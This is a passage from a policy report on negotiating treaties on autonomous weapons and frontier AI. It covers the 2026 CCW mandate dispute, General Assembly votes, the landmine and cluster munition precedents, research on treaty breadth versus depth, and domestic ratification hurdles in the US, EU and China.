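| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
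| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework convention with five protocols. The idea lasted only a few hours. By two in the morning the pro-treaty states had given up any commitment to a binding result, hoping to bring in Russia and the United States. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", so the delegates removed both terms.

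Delegates said in the hallways that Russia's representative claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Other governments can't check a claim like this. If it was true, a longer conference might have given Moscow time to send new instructions, but more time would probably not have helped if it was a tactic.

Responsibility for the outcome is also disputed. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that one diplomat told AFP that only a single delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, answered that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had acted in bad faith while the Americans had looked for a way to reach consensus, though the United States remained reluctant to accept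 a binding treaty. It seems that Russia kept "negotiate" out of the text, while American reluctance had already helped to remove the commitment to a protocol. It is unknown whether the United States would have blocked a negotiating mandate by itself, because Russia's objection meant it did not have to decide.

### China and the European states

Accounts differ about where China and several European governments stood. The Guardian's report listed European and NATO states, China and Iran among those that supported or were open to a new protocol. It then listed Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among the countries that opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement.

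France and Germany would apparently have accepted a mandate to negotiate a treaty without insisting on one. In September France's delegate said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. In November France sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The German foreign ministry told heise online that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol that all parties could agree on, but did not rule out another kind of mandate. Britain's delegate asked in September for an approach with broad support and did not mention negotiations or legal form.

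China's position is less clear. Human Rights Watch listed it in 2021 among the countries calling for new law, but only on the use of autonomous weapons. China has since abstained on General Assembly resolutions, and in September 2026 its delegate asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, described China's policy to The Straits Times as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The consensus rule makes this ambiguity easy to maintain, because China doesn't have to state its position while another party is blocking the decision. For the same reason, the list of governments that objected in November is a poor guide to which ones would join a treaty.

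### How much did the verb matter?

Delegates clearly thought the two words meant different things. In September New Zealand called for a move "from discussion and elaboration to negotiation", which treats elaboration as work the group was already doing. At the same meeting the American delegate referred to "the elaboration of an instrument", so the final wording was close to language the United States had already used. Thöni said that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS, relayed by Yeni Şafak.

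Earlier mandates suggest that the verb does not decide the result, since "elaboration" led to a treaty on mercury and "negotiate" has produced none on fissile material. But the mercury talks were also meant to produce a binding agreement and allowed a vote as a last resort, and the 2026 mandate on autonomous weapons includes neither provision.

If Russia had accepted the 2 a.m. draft, the experts would have spent two years negotiating an instrument whose legal form was still open, and Russia could still have refused its consent at the end. The loss of the words "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate". Supporters of a ban could have cited those words to object that a list of good practices did not fulfil the mandate. Without them, an opponent can propose such a list and argue that it is an instrument like any other.

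The case is weak evidence that ambiguous wording damages negotiations. The parties turned to ambiguous wording only after clear wording had failed, and the clear wording failed because of the consensus rule. Any instrument will also need consensus. Under a two-thirds voting rule, the support of about 100 of the 128 parties would have been enough for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. But the consensus rule does not explain why Russia and the United States objected. Both are developing autonomous weapons, and Russia is fighting a war in which, according to Stop Killer Robots, armies have already tested or deployed them. A vote would have produced a stronger mandate, but probably not a treaty that either country would sign.

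### The General Assembly route

Governments can already vote on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General for a report. A year later it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and the 15 abstentions included China, India and Israel.

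Resolution 79/62 set up informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to every UN member. They could cover subjects neglected in the CCW talks, such as human rights law, ethics and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups. But the resolution did not open negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2024) attributes this to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States. The resolution's sponsors could probably have won a vote on a negotiating mandate anyway, but negotiations would have started without some of the countries whose weapons most concerned the sponsors.

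In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States and Israel now joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea in voting against, and China abstained again. The American government had changed since 2024 and the new resolution called for more, so we can't tell from the vote which change led the United States to oppose it.

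The number of supporters depends on what states are asked to support. By September 2026, 76 states had said they were ready to move to negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, or 55% of all CCW parties. In November more than 100 states wanted new law, and 163 had voted for the October resolution. Part of the difference arises because the Assembly has more members than the CCW. A government also risks little by voting for a resolution if it expects the main military powers to prevent the resolution from having any effect.

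Governments left the CCW to negotiate the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty disagree about whether to do the same. Løvold wants them to pursue a treaty elsewhere. Meyer's delegation regarded the CCW as the best path but would not wait for it indefinitely. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned in September that moving the talks would deepen divisions. Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. Singapore's argument is a strong objection to an early vote, although a treaty among willing states could still restrain its members and put some pressure on the rest.

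### A step forward or another delay?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November decision a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a legally binding instrument was "still open". Thöni emphasised that after more than ten years of discussion the parties had agreed to begin work on an international instrument. According to Anews, the experts may also recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Governments will then decide in two years.

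The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", though it wanted work on a treaty to continue. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and warned that delay would put civilians at risk. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the mandate lacked the steps needed to adopt new rules as the technology advances.

Nakamitsu, Thöni and the campaign groups all had a stake in how people saw the result. Nakamitsu and Thöni were defending a conference they had helped to run. The campaign groups had asked beforehand for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026), and by that standard almost any compromise was a failure.

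The text gives some support to the optimists. The experts must now work on a whole instrument, and they have two years to do it rather than the five the United States had wanted. They also recently produced an agreed document, although eight months later than the parties had preferred.

But the way they reached that agreement is also the best reason to expect another weak result. A few governments got large parts of the text deleted in the last week because the others needed their consent. The experts will need the same consent in 2028, and no major opponent of binding rules has said that it will accept them. The November mandate is therefore progress in what the parties have agreed to discuss, but it doesn't show that the main military powers are willing to give up more than before.

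## Who should be at the table when talks begin?

A few willing states can usually agree on stronger rules than a large and varied group can, but their rules bind only the states that join. If every state takes part and decisions require consensus, any reluctant state can weaken or block the text. Many scholars conclude that governments have to choose between broad participation and strong rules. The evidence for this trade-off is mixed, and a lot depends on whether the willing states are also the ones whose behaviour matters most.

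### Why consensus is hard in large groups

The CCW has 128 parties. Suppose each has a 99% chance of accepting a text and decides independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99^128, or about 28%. With ten parties, it would be about 90%. For 128 parties to have the same 90% chance, each would have to be more than 99.9% likely to accept.

Real governments don't decide independently, and many coordinate in blocs such as the European Union. If the 128 parties formed twelve blocs that always acted together, and each bloc had a 99% chance of accepting, the text would pass about 89% of the time. When only one government objects, the others can also change the odds by lobbying its capital, offering it something or threatening to move the talks elsewhere. India and China stopped trying to postpone the mercury committee once the others offered them a slightly later start.

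But governments can also influence one another to refuse. When one government objects firmly, other doubtful governments can stay quiet, as China could in November 2026. And if one party has only a 10% chance of accepting, the text can't have more than a 10% chance of passing, whether there are five parties or 128. The 28% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any real negotiation, though it shows how quickly small doubts add up. A larger group is also more likely to include a determined opponent.

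When a text meets objections, delegates usually weaken it until nobody objects, as the experts on autonomous weapons did in September 2026. A large group can therefore end up with a shallow agreement.

### Starting small and growing

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that a large organisation tends to achieve deeper cooperation if it starts with a few committed members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with a simplified example. Eleven states differ in how much pollution they would like to allow, and the members of a treaty vote on a single limit for all members. Under majority voting, the limit preferred by the middle member wins. That member is the sixth-strictest state if all eleven join, but the third-strictest if only the five strictest join.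 The founders can then admit other states as those states become willing to accept a limit close to the founders' own.

A hypothetical example shows how much the founders give up until other states join. Suppose that without a treaty, the eleven states would emit 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 units. A limit of 3 units among the five strictest states would cut the total by only 3 units. A limit of 6 for all eleven would cut it by 15, as long as the cleaner states did not increase their emissions. If the other six states later joined the small treaty at its original limit, the cut would be 36. The case for starting small therefore depends on outsiders later accepting strict terms. Starting with all eleven is also risky, because a state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to sign.

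*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models membership over time and gives some support to the bet, since a coalition that starts small can become large. It also finds a trade-off between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones. Chacha and Nussipov study trade agreements in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*. They argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth affects the first agreement among a group of states, because a large founding group has more varied preferences, and they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. If the same is true of AI, the choice of participants matters most for the first mandate.

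### When members can have different duties

Gilligan argued that the trade-off comes from requiring all members to accept the same limit. In his model, one state proposes a separate limit for each state it invites, and the treaty takes effect only if they all accept. In his main example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. Each state wants the others to emit nothing. The table shows the results when state 1 makes the proposal.

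| | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

States 2, 3 and 4 are willing to make deeper cuts if the reluctant fifth state joins the treaty and makes cuts too. State 5 cuts its emissions by only a third, while they cut theirs by almost nine tenths. Voters in those three states might well resent this, but they would still be better off than under a treaty without state 5.

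State 5, however, would be better off staying out, because it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any itself. It accepts only because the model does not let the others proceed without it. Gilligan acknowledged this limitation, since most real treaties take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them. His argument is therefore weakest for problems where states have a strong incentive to stay out and benefit from others' efforts.

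Separate duties also take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering all states the same agreement wastes incentives, because states that would have joined for less get the same terms as states with high costs. Tailored bilateral deals avoid this waste but require many more negotiations. If each pair of the CCW's 128 parties signed its own agreement, there would be 8,128 agreements.

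Schmidt and Ockenfels found that unequal groups did better with one common minimum. This seems to contradict Gilligan, but every member of those groups wanted a fairly high minimum. A common minimum is a good choice for such a group. If one member wants a very low minimum or none, the others can exclude that member or give it a separate duty.

Some rules have to be the same for everyone. Gilligan gives the example of the euro, whose members share one money supply, and a ban on a weapon is similar. A promise never to let an AI model decide on a nuclear launch would be equally strict for every country, but a duty to report on large training runs could vary with the number and size of a country's developers.

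### Which treaties attract members

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked for the trade-off in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each text included features such as numerical targets or monitoring. They then compared how many countries had ratified each treaty by 2006, allowing for its subject and how long it had been open to ratification.

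| Feature of the treaty | Ratifications compared with treaties without it |
|---|---|
| Numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more |
| Assistance for any member | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |
| A secretariat of its own | 34% fewer |

Bernauer and his co-authors had expected monitoring and enforcement to deter countries and a secretariat to attract them. They concluded that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members and can offset demanding targets with assistance. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has targets, monitoring, enforcement and help for developing countries. Their model used these features to predict 145 ratifications, and the protocol had 164.

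The finding on monitoring is weaker than it looks because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had monitoring, and, as they recognised, many of these provisions may have had little effect. The very large figure for assistance probably has another explanation too. Governments tend to promise help to developing countries when they are writing a treaty for the whole world. The sample also included agreements of mainly European interest, such as one on transporting animals, which few developing countries had reason to join in any case.

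The study also leaves out any talks that failed over a demand for strict inspections, and it counts every ratification equally, so a small island state adds as much to participation as the United States. The results are a reasonable guide to attracting members to a finished treaty, but they are little help in deciding whom to invite to the first session or how to win over a particular military power.

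### How the landmine and cluster munitions bans left the CCW

Governments that could not get a ban through the CCW have twice negotiated one without its most reluctant members. In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited governments that wanted a ban on antipersonnel mines to a meeting in Ottawa, where the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return to sign a treaty by the end of the following year. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean border. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the 122 states that signed the treaty in December.

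Nine years later the CCW parties faced a similar choice on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of these bombs fail to explode and can kill civilians long afterwards. At the review conference of November 2006, six states proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. A campaign group counted 27 supporters by the last day, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008). But the parties did not reach consensus, and agreed only that experts should discuss the subject further in 2007. Norway then announced that it would hold its own conference in Oslo.

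The American delegate was disappointed by Norway's announcement and said that only the CCW could bring producers and users of the weapons together with defenders of humanitarian values. Australia would have liked a negotiating mandate but insisted that a treaty had to include the major producers and users. The British delegate regretted that some states had given up before the discussions ended. On the other side, the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, noted that two thirds of the states ready to negotiate had stocks of their own, so most of them had something to lose.

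In February 2007, 46 states agreed in Oslo to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This mandate specified the legal form and the deadline but left open which munitions caused unacceptable harm. It also restricted who could take part, because governments had to accept the idea of a ban to join the process. Negotiators agreed on the text in Dublin in May 2008. Britain and Australia joined the treaty despite earlier reservations, as did France, Germany and Japan. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out.

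States outside the Oslo treaty then tried to negotiate weaker rules in the CCW. In 2011 the United States supported a protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980, and argued that it would cover most of the world's stocks. About 50 states, many of them parties to the Oslo treaty, objected that it would make the newer weapons look acceptable, and the proposal failed. The Oslo treaty may therefore have prevented a weaker agreement with wider membership. Whether civilians lost protection as a result depends on how many old weapons the protocol would actually have removed.

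### What members and outsiders did next

The cluster munitions treaty now has 112 parties, according to Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* adds that 42 parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions. This information comes from the Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigns for the treaty, but the destroyed stocks are fairly good evidence of the treaty's depth, because these countries gave up weapons they had already paid for. The lack of use is weaker evidence, because the states that joined were probably the least likely to use cluster munitions anyway.

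States outside the treaty have changed much less. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which is a party, used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The coalition recorded 314 people killed or injured in 2024 and 1,063 in 2025, including 927 in Ukraine. It also found new production in nine countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia.

For a time, the treaty seemed to influence a few countries outside it. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped production in 2016, and Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had too. But the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that Israel has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the United States. The pattern on landmines is similar. The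 United States almost entirely stopped using antipersonnel mines after 1991, then agreed in November 2024 to supply them to Ukraine. Stigma may have restrained these governments in peacetime, or they may have had little need for the weapons until a large war began.

Both treaties have also lost members because of the war. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty, the first by any party, took effect in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which is not bound by either treaty. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both, so fear of an unbound neighbour does not always lead to withdrawal. But the exits show that a treaty that starts with willing states may lose some of them if the most dangerous outsider never joins.

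### When a treaty takes effect

Negotiators can put off the question of participation by writing it into the rules on entry into force, which state who must ratify a treaty before it binds anyone.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time from signing to taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 states with two thirds of the consumption of the chemicals | 15 months |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force |
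| Landmines, 1997 | Any 40 states | 15 months |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Any 30 states | 20 months |

The test ban's list names the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors. Several governments, including Britain, China and Russia, did not want to give up testing unless India, Israel and Pakistan did too. Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but have not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

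The General Assembly vote got around India's veto over the text, but the list gave India and 43 other states a veto over whether the treaty would take effect. Even if each state had independently been 99% likely to ratify, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been only 64%. But a state that ratifies such a treaty need not worry about being bound while its rivals are free. Many governments have also respected the ban without waiting for it to take effect, and in the 25 years after 1998 only North Korea tested nuclear weapons.

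A treaty can be set to take effect once the states that have ratified it account for a certain share of the problem. This is a compromise between requiring particular states to ratify and requiring a certain number of them. When the Montreal Protocol took effect, its members accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, according to Gilligan. A threshold of this kind can still give one state a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, with 36%, refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

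### Who matters for frontier AI

Companies in the United States and China develop most frontier AI. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the data covered only a fraction of the world's supercomputers. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Talks among perhaps half a dozen governments could therefore cover most frontier developers and some of their most important suppliers.

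This seems to favour starting with a small group that includes the United States and China. The processes for landmines and cluster munitions began with willing states and left out the main military powers. A frontier AI treaty negotiated that way, without the United States and China, would cover few of the developers whose models cause most concern. A treaty between those two countries would cover far more, but they would start with deep distrust and might not agree at all. The better precedents for talks between them are the 1963 test ban and the INF Treaty, which the most heavily armed states negotiated among themselves.

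Excluded states could still affect the result. Some could host developers who wanted to avoid the rules, if they had enough electricity and could get the chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could refuse to enforce export restrictions they had no part in writing, though American pressure would make this difficult. Large markets such as the EU can set their own conditions for selling a model there. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), people in any country can copy and modify the model.

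Outsiders would also benefit from some of the members' restraint without joining, since everyone would be safer if the members made dangerous models less likely. Gilligan distinguishes benefits like this from ones that members can keep to themselves, such as lower tariffs. An AI agreement could include some benefits for members only, perhaps access to chips, safety tests or early warnings about attacks. These would give outsiders a reason to join, much as assistance seems to have done for environmental treaties.

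A small group would also lack the consent of most of the people its decisions affect. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant AI bodies. He draws on a 2024 report in which a UN advisory body counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven leading initiatives outside the UN. If the two leading powers set limits on who may train the largest models, other governments could reasonably suspect them of protecting their own lead. India made a similar complaint for decades about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to keep their nuclear weapons.

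It is hard to say how much this lack of legitimacy would weaken an agreement. Outsiders resented the INF Treaty less than they might have, because it restricted only the two countries that signed it. For the same reason, most other governments would probably accept an agreement between the United States and China to limit their own developers. An agreement that restricted what other countries could buy or build would be much harder to justify if those countries had no part in negotiating it. The participants could reduce the problem by admitting other states as observers and publishing the terms on which they could later join, both before the first members had settled everything.

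They would also have to choose when the agreement takes effect. If states with two thirds of the world's AI computing power had to join first, the United States could probably block it alone. Requiring the United States and China by name would give each an explicit veto. If any 30 states were enough, the agreement could take effect without either, and its members would have to decide how long to accept limits that the leading developers did not share.

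## How do parties' domestic oversight systems limit what a mandate can ask?

Each government that takes part in the negotiations also has to win approval for the result at home. A legislature, ministry or ruling party can reject a text that the negotiators have accepted, or fail to carry it out. If a mandate requires something that one of these bodies won't approve, the talks may produce a treaty that its country never joins.

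### Two negotiations at once

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with foreign governments at one level, and their constituents at home decide whether to approve the deal at the other. Putnam's constituents include any group whose consent or cooperation the deal needs, so his argument also covers countries without free elections. In 1930, for example, Japan's armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty.

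A negotiator's win-set is the set of deals that constituents would approve. Suppose countries E and F are negotiating over what share of large AI training runs their developers must report. E's legislature would approve any treaty that covers at least 30% of them, and F's would approve any that covers at most 60%, so the win-sets overlap between 30% and 60%. If F's constitution required a two-thirds vote instead of a simple majority, F's limit might fall to 40%, and the countries could still agree, on terms that suit F better. If the limit fell to 25%, they could not agree. A mandate that called for reporting at least half of all runs would be within F's limit under a simple majority, but not under the two-thirds rule.

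A small win-set can therefore help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything more. During talks on the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But a small win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, when a government breaks a promise because it can't get approval at home. Other governments may find it hard to distinguish this from bad faith, just as they could not check whether Russia's delegate really lacked instructions in November 2026. Putnam noted that governments sometimes demand that the other side secure negotiating room at home before the talks open, which is when the parties write the mandate.

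Domestic disagreement can also make a deal easier. In one of Putnam's examples, 45% of constituents would accept treaty A but not B, 45% would accept B but not A, and 10% would accept either. Both treaties would win 55% of the vote, so the negotiator could agree to whichever one the other country preferred. In a country where 90% accepted only A and 10% accepted either, B would fail. Instructions that tied the negotiator to A in advance could prevent a deal in the divided country, but would do no harm in the other, where only A could pass anyway. The advantage of division depends on the voting rule, because the divided country could ratify neither treaty if approval required two thirds of the vote.

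Putnam's main case was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and used the summit to get it. Putnam thought the three governments would very probably not have done as much without the deal, though he admitted this was hard to establish.

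### Approval in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so 34 can block one when all 100 vote. Presidents usually avoid this by making executive agreements, which can rest on an ordinary act of Congress, existing law or the president's own powers. The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury by executive agreement in November 2013, before any other country, because the government considered existing American law enough to meet the treaty's obligations.

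A 1961 law restricts this route by barring the president from accepting militarily significant limits on American arms without a treaty or new legislation, and it could well apply to an agreement on military AI. A new president can also usually end an executive agreement alone. Senate consent gives only limited protection against withdrawal. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, but President Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without seeking senators' approval.

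The European Union imposes more control at the start. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, which represents the member states, authorises negotiations. It can also give directives to the negotiator, normally the European Commission, as it did for the mercury talks. The Council then decides whether to sign and conclude the treaty, usually by qualified majority, and in many fields it needs the European Parliament's consent. If the treaty also covers powers that belong to the member states, each of them may have to ratify it too.

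Members of the Parliament may want more than the Commission has authority to seek. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that they have called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications. They can refuse consent to a weak treaty, but they can't order the Commission to negotiate a stronger one.

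In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies important treaties, and the State Council (the cabinet) can approve lesser agreements. The Communist Party's leaders make the decision before either body acts. A foreign government therefore has little reason to fear a surprise defeat in the legislature, but it can't easily tell whether the diplomats it meets have the leadership's support. Approval can also stall without a public vote, as it has for the nuclear test ban treaty, which the Chinese government sent to the Congress more than 25 years ago.

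| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises talks | The president | The Council | Party leaders and the State Council |
| Who approves a major treaty | Two thirds of senators present | The Council, often with Parliament's consent | The Congress's Standing Committee, after the party leadership |
| Easier route | Executive agreement | Provisional application before all approvals are complete | State Council approval |
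| Main risk to other parties | A minority of senators, or the next president | Late or narrow negotiating authority | Negotiators with little power over other agencies |

### Do domestic hurdles reduce ratification?

Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, tested whether demanding treaties and demanding constitutional requirements keep countries from ratifying. They followed about 160 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000, recording for each year whether a country ratified a treaty open to it. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: quantified targets, monitoring or enforcement, and procedures for settling disputes. By this definition, the 1992 UN climate convention was soft and its Kyoto Protocol was hard.

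In any given year, a country's odds of ratifying a hard treaty were about 24% lower than its odds of ratifying a soft one. If a country had a 1% chance of ratifying a soft treaty each year, it would have about an 18% chance of having joined after twenty years, compared with 14% for a hard treaty. Requiring the legislature's approval made no significant difference by itself. But where the constitution required a supermajority, the odds were about a third lower than where the legislature had no vote. The United States alone did not account for this difference.

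One possible explanation for the finding on ordinary legislative approval is that governments can usually count on a majority in their own parliament and may avoid signing treaties that would fail there. The study covers only finished treaties, so it can't show how often negotiators weakened a text to suit a legislature.

Spilker and Koubi also used a classification of constitutions as they stood in 2007, even for votes held up to 57 years earlier. However, their results held when they excluded countries that had gone through a political transition. Their measure of obligation records whether a treaty's targets are exact, not how demanding they are. Studies also differ on the effect of hard treaties. Bernauer and colleagues, whose coding of the treaties Spilker and Koubi used, found that treaties with dispute procedures received more ratifications. For a mandate, the clearest warning concerns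 exact duties for a party that needs a supermajority to ratify.

Spilker and Koubi expected their results to apply less to treaties whose parties can punish violations in kind, as they can in trade. Countries that exchange AI incident reports could stop sending them to a partner that stopped first, so monitoring may deter fewer governments in these exchanges than it does in environmental treaties.

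### From Berlin to Paris

A mandate can conflict with the views of a body that must approve the treaty, as happened in the climate talks. In April 1995 the parties to the UN climate convention met in Berlin and agreed to negotiate, by 1997, "a protocol or another legal instrument" that would set emission limits with dates for developed countries. The Berlin Mandate also ruled out new commitments for developing countries, which had contributed much less to past emissions and argued that rich countries should act first. President Clinton's delegation accepted these terms.

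On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the final session in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution introduced by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed signing any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for developed countries without specific commitments from developing countries in the same period. The resolution was not binding, but it showed negotiators that a treaty faithful to their mandate would almost certainly fail in the Senate.

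The Clinton administration tried to include developing countries, but those countries could cite the mandate, and in Kyoto they even had an article on voluntary commitments deleted. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

Even if the protocol had covered every country, it might still have fallen short of 67 votes in the Senate. The 95 senators included some who wanted a treaty that bound China and others who wanted no treaty, and the clause on economic harm gave both groups a second reason to object. But under the Berlin Mandate, the negotiators could not find out, because they could not offer the Senate what it had asked for without asking all the parties to reopen the terms of the talks.

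The parties wrote a different mandate in Durban in December 2011. It called for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" that would apply to all parties. The European Union had wanted a commitment to a binding treaty, and India had resisted one. Their delegates worked out the phrase "an agreed outcome with legal force" in a huddle on the conference floor, more than a day after the meeting was due to end.

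| | Berlin Mandate, 1995 | Durban mandate, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes on new commitments | Developed countries | All parties |
| Legal form | A protocol or another legal instrument | The same, or an "agreed outcome with legal force" |
| Emission limits | Required, with dates | Not specified |
| Deadline | 1997 | 2015 |
| Result | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
| American participation | Signed, never ratified | Joined without a Senate vote, left twice |

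The Paris Agreement of December 2015 is a binding treaty, but each country chooses its own emissions target and has no legal duty to meet it. Parties must submit a new target every five years and report on their progress. Negotiators designed some of these terms so that President Obama could join by executive agreement. In the last hours of the talks, they found a sentence stating that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. American officials believed this wording would require Senate consent, so the conference changed "shall" to "should". Obama joined in September 2016, on the same day as China, and the agreement took effect that November.

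Leaving the legal form open had two serious drawbacks. Countries' targets are together too weak to meet the agreement's goals, and UNEP estimated in late 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C even if every government met its target. American membership also came to depend on who was president. Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, President Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office, and a second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

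Part of this problem would probably have arisen under any mandate. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it was on course to miss its binding target. In January 2026 Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, even though the Senate had approved it. The executive route made it easier for the United States to leave, but also to return, since Biden needed no vote.

The change of mandate is only one reason Paris attracted members. By 2011 China was the largest emitter, so its exemption was harder to defend than in 1995. Renewable energy became much cheaper before 2015, and Obama and Xi Jinping announced their targets together a year before the Paris conference. Given these changes, several mandates might have led to an agreement, though one that exempted China would have been very unlikely to.

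### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its member governments instructed a Committee on Artificial Intelligence to draft a legally binding instrument "of a transversal character", meaning it would cover all sectors. They opened the talks to countries outside Europe and asked for general principles that encouraged innovation. These terms of reference settled the legal form early but left open how far the duties would extend to companies. The Council of the EU did not authorise the Commission to negotiate for the EU until November 2022, more than seven months after the committee first met.

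The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Press reports at the time said the United States led a group that wanted the treaty to bind public authorities and let each country decide whether to include companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered.

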